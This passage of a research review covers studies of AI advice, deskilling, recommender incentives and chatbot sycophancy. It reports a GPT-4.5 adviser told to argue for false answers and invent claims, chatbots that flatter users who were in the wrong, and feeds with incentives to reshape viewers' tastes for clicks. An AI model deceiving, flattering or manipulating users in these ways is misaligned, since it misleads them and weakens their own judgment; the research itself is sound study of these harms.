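A stricter test is to give the chatbot a bad aim. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of experiments that did this with psychology undergraduates. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and stated how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

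The student then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and was allowed to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The researchers wanted to know whether its record in the first four conversations would affect how many students it won over. They had told all the students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

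With two possible answers there is no such thing as moving a quarter of the way, so the researchers counted the students who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Experiment | The student's own fifth answer | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Switched, if the adviser had always been right | Switched, if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low confidence | Yes | 95% | 61% |
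| 2 | Low confidence | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | High confidence, correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | High confidence, correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Some students would switch answers by chance. A student who is completely unsure might change her answer half the time, and one who is certain never would, so the researchers set the chance rate at (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the student's confidence from 0 to 1. That rate is about 40% for the first experiment and about 3% for the third.

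The third experiment is the most informative because the adviser's last answer was always false and the students began about 95% sure of the true one. When students never learned the correct answers, 48% of those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still gave up the true answer on the fifth question. The figure for an adviser with a perfect record was 38%, which is not reliably different. When students did learn the correct answers, 67% gave up the true answer if the adviser had always been right until then, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong, so a good record made them more likely to accept its first false answer.

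Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. Overall, 17% of them adopted the false answer, compared with 42% of those who talked with the chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when it came with bad reasons. The two findings are compatible if people reject reasons that they can see are bad. A chatbot that is good at making false claims sound reasonable can still persuade them, especially on a subject they don't know well.

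Students who learned the correct answers became warier of an adviser that was always wrong. In the first experiment, the share who switched to its answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. At the end, they rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7, against 3.0 for the adviser that had been right. But they thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them, when in fact someone had. A person who suspects only honest mistakes might go on trusting an adviser that is working against her.

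Without the correct answers, students learned much less. They rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0), but they switched to its answers just as readily. In the early conversations, they resisted false claims better than true ones on questions where they felt sure, but they were no warier later. Their trust in the chatbot started high and fell only when they saw proof of its errors.

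In a fourth experiment, which recruited American adults and told them the correct answers, GPT-5 was more persuasive than humans, winning agreement in 83% of conversations compared with 65%. Jones and colleagues also found that knowledge gave some protection. Across the experiments, people who were only 50% sure of their view were about as easy to move to a false answer as to a true one. Among people who were 90% sure, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People who lost skills would therefore have less knowledge to check advice against, even if they could still refuse it.

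### Why trust, reports and behaviour disagree

The experiments on donations and on wrong answers show that people can trust an adviser without deferring to it, and can also defer to one they don't trust. Maier's participants trusted the chatbot much more than they trusted people but gave no more or less because of it. When nobody told Jones's students the correct answers, they noticed more errors in the always-wrong adviser but still followed its advice.

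Trust ratings partly measure how pleasant an adviser is. In the donation experiment, people who found their adviser more agreeable also thought it less manipulative, whether or not it was human. Approval at the time of the advice is also a poor guide to what people will think of it once they have acted on it. Users of Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for distortion, but less often than usual to those that showed signs of an action they regretted.

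Reports of following advice are unreliable for other reasons too. Much of what a chatbot recommends is what a sensible person would do anyway, such as talking to her manager or going to bed earlier, so she can truthfully say she followed the advice even if it didn't change what she did. Some participants may also misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. Paying people according to their choices removes much of this problem, but it limits researchers to small decisions, such as how to split a prize that participants probably won't win, which have little in common with choosing a career.

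The clearest difference between the experiments, however, is whether the chatbot had been told to push people towards something. GPT-4.5 had a target for each question and moved large numbers of students towards it, while ChatGPT-5.5 had no target for the donations and no detectable effect on them. Chatbots can also sway people when money is involved. Jones and colleagues point to earlier studies in which chatbots told to persuade people affected how they used their money, including their gifts to charity.

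There is therefore good evidence for Premise 1, that people act on AI advice, as a description of what people say they do, but weaker evidence that the advice causes their actions. The claim about control also requires that people follow bad advice, and they do on factual questions where they feel unsure. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 succeeded about as often with false answers (82%) as with true ones (76%), so whoever wrote its instructions could lead most students to whichever answer they chose. This is a high degree of control under the definition based on a range of outcomes, but it covers only something very small, a student's answer to a factual question.

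It is unclear whether the result extends to major life decisions. Someone choosing a husband or a profession usually has strong feelings about it, as the donors did, and months to ask other people, while the students had five minutes and nobody else to consult. But an AI adviser could have more influence on regular users, who may have years of stored history with it, than on the students, who had none. The students were also adults, and teenagers bring serious matters to chatbots too.

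The other difference is that people seem to get worse feedback on large decisions than in the experiments. Jones and colleagues note that the results of career or financial advice arrive late and have many causes, so people can rarely tell whether the adviser was at fault. A school-leaver who trains as an accountant on a chatbot's advice may need ten years to find out whether the work suits her, and she will never find out whether nursing would have suited her better.

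## Losing the ability to decide without AI

The direct way to find out whether people have come to depend on an AI system is a withdrawal test, in which researchers take the system away and see what people can still do, how much time or money they lose, and how distressed they become. Records of conversations, like those that Sharma and colleagues analysed, can show that someone consults Claude every evening, but not how she would manage without it.

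Researchers compare people who have lost access to an AI system either with themselves before they had it or with similar people who never had it. Comparing them with themselves while they had the system would show only that it was useful, because anyone who loses a useful tool does worse at first. A cyclist who has to walk is slower than she was on her bicycle, but it would be more worrying if she walked more slowly than she used to, or than people who had never owned a bicycle.

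Three different losses can show up in such a test. A doctor who relies on software to spot signs of disease may lose her own skill at spotting them. A pupil who copies answers may never learn the skill, and so has none to recover. A third person may still have the skill but no longer trust herself to use it. For example, she may be unable to email her landlord without asking a chatbot whether the tone is right.

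### Mathematics with and without GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school performed when AI help was withdrawn. The test took place in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems on it, and then they sat a closed-book exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

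The classes differed only in how they practised. In the main sample, 320 pupils used their notes and textbooks. Another 242 used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request. The remaining 277 used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model. The researchers gave it the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to ask for the pupil's own work, offer small hints and never reveal the full solution.

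During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the textbook pupils. The exam was hard and the textbook pupils averaged 32 marks out of 100, so this was a loss of about five marks. The GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the textbook pupils, so GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented the loss but didn't raise exam scores.

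The loss seems to have come from copying. Pupils most often sent GPT Base some version of "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered pupils' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Pupils who had studied its faulty methods would probably have repeated them in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and missed the practice that the others got. These pupils failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they had.

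A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would raise practice scores, but students wouldn't learn any more from copying its answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, reports no significant difference in learning between model versions, though the versions it discusses are also old. The greater weakness of the Turkish experiment is that the exam came straight after practice, so the experiment cannot show how long the loss lasts.

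### Newer models and longer records

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with GPT-5 and American adults. In the most careful of its three experiments, 585 people worked through a series of fraction problems, about half of them with a chatbot preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a reading experiment with 168 people, the figures were 76% and 89%.

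The people who had lost the chatbot also gave up more often in the reading experiment, skipping 8% of the final questions compared with 1% for the others. In the fractions experiment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the decline in the fractions experiment was among the 61% of people given the chatbot who said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. All these groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

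The loss appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes of use, which is striking but also a reason for caution, because people are unlikely to forget fractions that quickly. The participants may have been less practised, or annoyed at losing their helper, and Liu and colleagues did not test them again later. In the fractions experiments, pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up.

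*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer record, from the online mathematics platform ALEKS. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving lines and points on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and only 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. College students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised ones.

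College students' odds of answering a word problem correctly under supervision fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get half of them right, that would mean about 43%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the actual fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute this pattern to "cognitive surrender", in which students accept AI answers without reasoning through the problems. Their explanation fits the pattern well, but the records don't show which students used AI, and FutureEd cautions that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

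### When unaided scores rise

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and the rest could not. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored about 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the group that had been allowed AI was still ahead by 3.9 percentage points and wrote better essays unaided.

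How the students used AI may explain this. According to the conversation logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% had it write the essay for them and 27% did both. A week later, the 9% had lost their advantage in essay quality, but they were only about seven people, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Experiments on workers have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI did substantially worse on a later unaided test. They also cite Autor and colleagues, who found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft and learn from it.

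Purpose-built tutors have produced some of the clearest gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who received no help. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues built a physics tutor called PS2 Pal. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises their randomised trial, in which students showed greater learning immediately after using the tutor than after an active-learning class. But Kestin told the education reporter Jill Barshay that, as a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones, and that current AI was poor at anything that required knowing a lot about a student.

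PS2 Pal and GPT Tutor both ask the student to try first, reveal the solution in steps, if at all, and work from answers that a teacher has supplied. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* adds that Kestin's team kept PS2 Pal's replies to a few sentences to avoid overwhelming students. Some schools also keep a person in charge. In the British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked the messages an AI model drafted for pupils and approved the vast majority without edits.

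An ordinary chatbot can help in much the same way if the user asks for explanations, but many users don't. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. How people use the time they save also matters. Contractor and Reyes's students had a fixed study period and knew their performance would affect their pay. They spent more of that period reading, whereas the students on ALEKS could finish sooner.

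### Doctors who already had the skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether using AI can weaken a skill that doctors already have. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

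Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. The researchers suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it.

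A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not rule this out. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unaided rate before it arrived. This difference could be due to chance, but a change in the patients would help explain both it and the fall in the unaided rate.

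*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a full withdrawal test. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. The rates in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for less experienced doctors. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it.

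Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss might disappear once people work without the system again. Their own trial could have missed a loss, though, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, and all of them had gained months of practice by then. Evidence of fading skill in medicine is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

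### Confidence after withdrawal

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner after losing a chatbot. Its instant answers may make ordinary effort seem slow, and people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Either could lead people to ask for help they don't need and so get even less practice. The experiments did not test these explanations, and a skipped fraction problem could equally be a sign of boredom.

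The evidence on how people judge their own abilities points towards too much confidence rather than too little. The Turkish pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A person who overrates her ability has little reason to practise, and may discover the problem only when the system is unavailable. Someone who has lost confidence may instead keep asking for advice on decisions she could make well herself. Only a test of how people make personal decisions after losing access to AI would show whether AI has this effect.

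### The calculator objection

People have given up many skills without much harm. Many adults would struggle to do long division or find their way without Google Maps. A defender of AI can argue that losing a skill is harmless if the tool stays available and the person doesn't need the skill to judge how her life is going. Navigation usually meets both conditions. A driver who can't read a map can still tell whether she has arrived.

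Bastani and colleagues accept the comparison with calculators but see two differences. ChatGPT covers a much wider range of intellectual work, and it often makes mistakes. Since 2023, that range has widened further, though mistakes have become less common. They also mention that American aviation regulators advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot, because it can fail and the plane may crash if the pilot cannot fly without it.

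Relying on AI may also set children back more than adults, because a child who never learns a skill may also miss the skills that build on it. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never understands them cannot go on to algebra. An adult who forgets fractions loses only that skill.

These experiments show that people who get answers from AI can end up less able to do the same exercises alone. But the second premise of the argument about the next generation is about making decisions, and none of the experiments took AI away from someone making a major one. Whether the effect extends to running one's own life depends on which part of a decision the person hands over.

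A school-leaver choosing a career needs information about courses, salaries and vacancies. She loses little by letting a chatbot collect it, because a careers adviser or a library could provide the same information, though more slowly. She also has to decide how much she would give up for a higher salary, and recognise whether she enjoyed a week's work experience in a hospital. If she can't do that, she has no standard for judging the chatbot's recommendation, and without the chatbot she would have no way to choose a career even if she had all the information.

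Ending a relationship depends even more on things that only the person knows. Someone who has Claude write a breakup message may only be saving the effort of finding the words. But many difficult conversations happen face to face, with no time to ask for a script. And to decide whether to leave, a woman has to notice how her partner treats her and how she feels about it. A chatbot relies largely on her account, so if she gets worse at noticing these things, its advice will probably get worse too.

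The objection is weakest when it comes to checking claims, because she would lose the skill she needs to tell whether the tool is working. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers kept following an adviser that was always wrong. She could check one chatbot against another, but this fails if both make the same mistake. She also has to realise that she needs to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice became less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

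## Systems that adapt to a person and change what that person wants

When a music app plays a listener more and more jazz, it may be adapting to a taste she already had, or it may be changing her taste. Its records would look much the same in both cases, because she would hear more jazz and skip fewer songs. The third premise of the argument, that systems change what people want, is true of the app only if it changed her taste.

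Personalisation is meant to fit a system's output to one person, using what the system knows or infers about them. To find out whether it also changes what people want, researchers must estimate what they would have wanted without it. A listener who took up jazz, for example, might have done so anyway because a friend plays the saxophone.

### How a system can gain by changing its user

Software designed to maximise clicks can sometimes get more of them by changing the person who clicks. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse such cases using the concept of an "instrumental control incentive". A system has this incentive over a variable when its decisions can raise its reward, the score its designers set it to maximise, by influencing that variable.

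The test starts with a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. If the arrows lead from the system's decision to a variable and on to the reward, the system can have a control incentive over that variable. In the paper's example, a feed's choice of posts affects a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the feed can have an incentive to influence her opinions. It has no incentive to influence the opinions she held before she opened the app, because it cannot change them.

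The formal definition isolates the part of the effect that runs through the variable. There is a control incentive over X if, under every best strategy, some decision d gives

Expected reward with X as d would make it ≠ expected reward with X as it is

while everything else stays the same. For the feed, this means imagining a user who sees an ordinary post but holds the opinions that an angry post would have given her. If that would change how often she is expected to click, the feed has a control incentive over her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a feed might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

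A small example shows how such an incentive works. Suppose a feed has 20 chances to show a viewer either a cooking clip or a celebrity quarrel. She clicks on the cooking clip with probability 0.6, however often she sees it. She clicks on the quarrel with probability 0.5 at first, and each showing raises this by 0.05 until it reaches 0.9. Always showing the cooking clip produces 20 × 0.6 = 12 expected clicks. Always showing the quarrel produces 6.3 over the first nine showings and 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 over the rest, for a total of 16.2.

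| Showings counted | Expected clicks, always showing A | Expected clicks, always showing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A system that considers only the next click will show A. One that plans at least six showings ahead will show B, and the viewer will end up clicking on 90% of the quarrels it shows her. The system only has to find, by trial and error, that showing B repeatedly brings more clicks in the end. It needs no concept of taste, and nobody told it to give her a taste for quarrels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of control incentive from intention. Intention concerns why a system chose its strategy, while a control incentive depends only on whether the best strategies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

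Designers can remove the incentive by changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Each showing of B would then count for 0.5, even if the viewer had come to like it more, so always showing B would score 10 and always showing A would score 12. But the model must describe the original user. If its training data include the effects of earlier posts, the incentive returns.

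Another remedy is to make the system short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, which creates a control incentive over all later states of the world. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that instead chooses each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and proves that this creates no such incentive.

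However, removing the incentive does not always prevent the change. Suppose the short-sighted feed sometimes picks items at random and happens to show the viewer B three times. Her probability of clicking on B is now 0.65, so the feed switches to B and keeps showing it. The feed had no incentive to change her, yet she ends up with the same taste for quarrels. Its designers could look at her clicks and honestly conclude that it was giving her what she wanted.

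### Simulated viewers and real feeds

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found the same pattern in simulations. They compared a short-sighted recommender with a far-sighted one trained by reinforcement learning. They scored the simulated viewers' choices by the viewers' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender.

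| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored 31% higher than the short-sighted one when judged by the viewers' current tastes. But the things they now chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. A penalty for shifting tastes largely solved the problem, though it lowered the far-sighted recommender's score by current tastes by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might consider it large.

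These simulated viewers were unusually easy to change. They followed an economic model in which people drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to see. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, because people form them by adjusting to the options they have. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change viewers' tastes, and they warn that the results may not carry over to real users. The simulation shows how a feed could change tastes, but doesn't measure how often this happens on real feeds.

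It is also unclear how far ahead real feeds optimise. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders had traditionally optimised for the short term, but by 2022 more companies were optimising for long-term engagement, with YouTube and Meta leading some of the work. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful preference change occurs in practice. Their account is now four years old and does not include the number of showings ahead that any working feed optimises for.

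A company's long-term testing could also favor feeds that change what people want, even when the software optimizes only for short-term results. Suppose a company runs two such feeds for six months and keeps the one people spend more time on. If that feed did better because its viewers had acquired a taste for quarrels, the company has selected for changing people, even if nobody there knows why the feed did better.

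### Five days with a chatbot

*Tailored to you* reports an experiment on personalisation by researchers at Google DeepMind. The 992 adults who completed it talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations. In the second, it received summaries of them. In the third, it received a profile that an AI model had written from a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality.

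With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to their chatbot, considered it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The average closeness rating was 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile, and these differences could easily be due to chance. People did notice the personalisation, since both personalised groups rated their chatbot much higher than the control group did on how well it knew them. Repeated exposure therefore seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

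After the five days, participants were also more likely to say that it is acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Of the study's results, this comes closest to a change in what people want, though someone can find a friendship acceptable without wanting it. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare participants with people who hadn't used one. Some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, and they may have been the people who liked the chatbot least.

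Personalisation had some effects, several of them unexpected. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they are familiar with it. That cannot fully explain the result, because on the first day the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. Its instructions on how to personalise may have made its replies less welcome. The group with profiles later closed most of the gap with the control group.

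The chatbot's memory seems to have led people to share more about themselves. In the transcripts, the number of personal details people shared grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although those people did not report sharing more than the others did. If the effect persists, a chatbot with memory could collect more information about its users without their noticing. In a separate task at the end, the people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more of its impossible ones.

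People became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their chatbot had no personal information about them or only memories of earlier conversations, but not if it started with a detailed profile of them. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

### Persuasion without much tailoring

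Research on political persuasion also suggests that personalisation matters less than people often assume. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that tailored their arguments to a person's demographic details or initial opinions. According to *Tailored to you*, this tailoring had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its training after the initial stage or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions.

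*Tailored to you* also describes experiments more favourable to tailoring, in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits. People found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones, and the messages also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate. The results may differ partly because a chatbot can respond to whatever a person says, even if it knows nothing about her beforehand, while a message written in advance has to be based on a guess about her concerns.

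*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was also more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in typed conversation. That setting may favour AI, because a chatbot can produce paragraphs of facts in seconds while a human cannot use her voice or face, so the gap might be smaller in person.

Persuading someone doesn't always change what she wants. A woman who learns from a chatbot that a charity saves lives cheaply may donate more because she has always wanted to save lives. The chatbot changed her belief about how to save them, while the feed that gave its viewer a taste for quarrels changed what that viewer enjoys. Evidence that AI can persuade people therefore supports premise 1, that people act on AI advice, more directly than premise 3. The persuaders in these experiments also had a goal, unlike the chatbot in the lottery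 experiment by Maier and colleagues, which mostly went along with its users' plans.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that it can change how people judge themselves.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than humans on average. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also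 endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. People whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot disapproved, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, and the effects were larger.

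Participants' behaviour differed as well as their ratings. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that a reply came from an AI system rather than a human, although they trusted it less.

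People rated replies from the chatbot that agreed with them as better and more trustworthy, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. The word "dependence" in the title refers to this greater willingness. Being willing to return is much weaker than being unable to decide alone, and none of the experiments tested how people managed without the chatbot. Still, such preferences can make the problem worse if developers train models on users' ratings. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users of Claude also gave higher approval to conversations with potential for distortion, which suggests the same danger.

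The comparison with humans has drawn criticism. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the human answers to general questions came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that such answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where humans flatter one another too. A friend who hears about a quarrel is probably kinder than strangers on a forum that invites them to pass judgement.

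In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that no single human baseline is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often regard AI as a neutral outside opinion, and they obtained similar results with paid online workers. It is still unclear whether chatbots flatter people more than their friends do. This objection weakens the claim that chatbots are unusually sycophantic, but it hardly affects the live experiment, which compared one chatbot with another.

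A different weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show only the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and part of that difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live experiment, nobody could establish who had been at fault, so participants who became more certain they were right may have been right.

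### Can a follower also lead?

A sycophantic chatbot sides with whoever is using it. If a husband and wife each consult one about the same quarrel, each may come away more convinced that the other should apologise. This steers people consistently towards greater certainty and fewer apologies. But flattery alone cannot steer a school-leaver into nursing rather than law, because the chatbot would praise either choice.

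Selective flattery could influence people more. Most people who face a large decision have several half-formed wishes, and a chatbot could respond warmly to one and coolly to the rest. A school-leaver whose chatbot responded enthusiastically to every mention of nursing might choose it and believe the idea was entirely her own. None of these experiments tested selective flattery, but Cheng and colleagues set the chatbot in advance to approve or disapprove, and this affected what people intended to do. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions could therefore push users either way on at least some questions, though half of the participants who received the chatbot's approval still apologised or admitted fault.

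Flattery could also win trust that a system uses later. Similarly, in experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's good record made students more willing to accept its first false answer. But people were less willing to return to a chatbot that disapproved of them, so a company that depends on repeat visits has a commercial reason to follow users' wishes rather than steer them.

A system can change what someone wants even while it follows her choices. The short-sighted feed showed the viewer whatever she was most likely to click, except in three random trials, and those trials were enough to change what she watched from then on. This is not control, because no one chose where she would end up. But a company that understood the process could choose which items to try on her and still truthfully say that its feed only responded to her clicks.

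### One conversation, several days and many years

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from single conversations. Experiments have found that chatbots can change people's opinions and their willingness to apologise. The experiments randomly assigned people to different conversations, so the conversations probably caused the differences. But most of the changes concern a belief or an intention about one matter, and a person who becomes less willing to apologise may feel differently a few days later.

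Over several days, people come to find the chatbot more useful, feel closer to it and become more open to friendship with chatbots. Their feelings about other people may change too. *Tailored to you* cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. These effects matter more to the claim about the next generation than a changed opinion about one quarrel, because they affect whom people turn to. But the changes in *Tailored to you* were modest, and the study had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the chatbot caused.

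None of this shows what happens over years. Small daily changes could add up, level off or fade as the novelty wears off. In the two-clip example, the viewer's taste for quarrels stops growing after eight showings only because we set a ceiling of 0.9. If she became bored after 15 showings, a far-sighted feed might do better to vary what it showed her. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues can't resolve this, because they show where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

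A convincing test would assign people to different feeds or chatbots for years and then let all of them choose freely from the same large catalogue. If the viewer still chose clips of quarrels after leaving her feed, rather than going back to cooking clips, the feed would have changed what she wants and not only what she watched while she used it.

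## Schools, employers and welfare offices that decide by algorithm

A school-leaver can miss out on a job because software gave her application a low score, even if she has never heard of the software. She can avoid being scored only by not applying. Unlike a chatbot, the software can affect her life without gaining her trust or changing what she wants.

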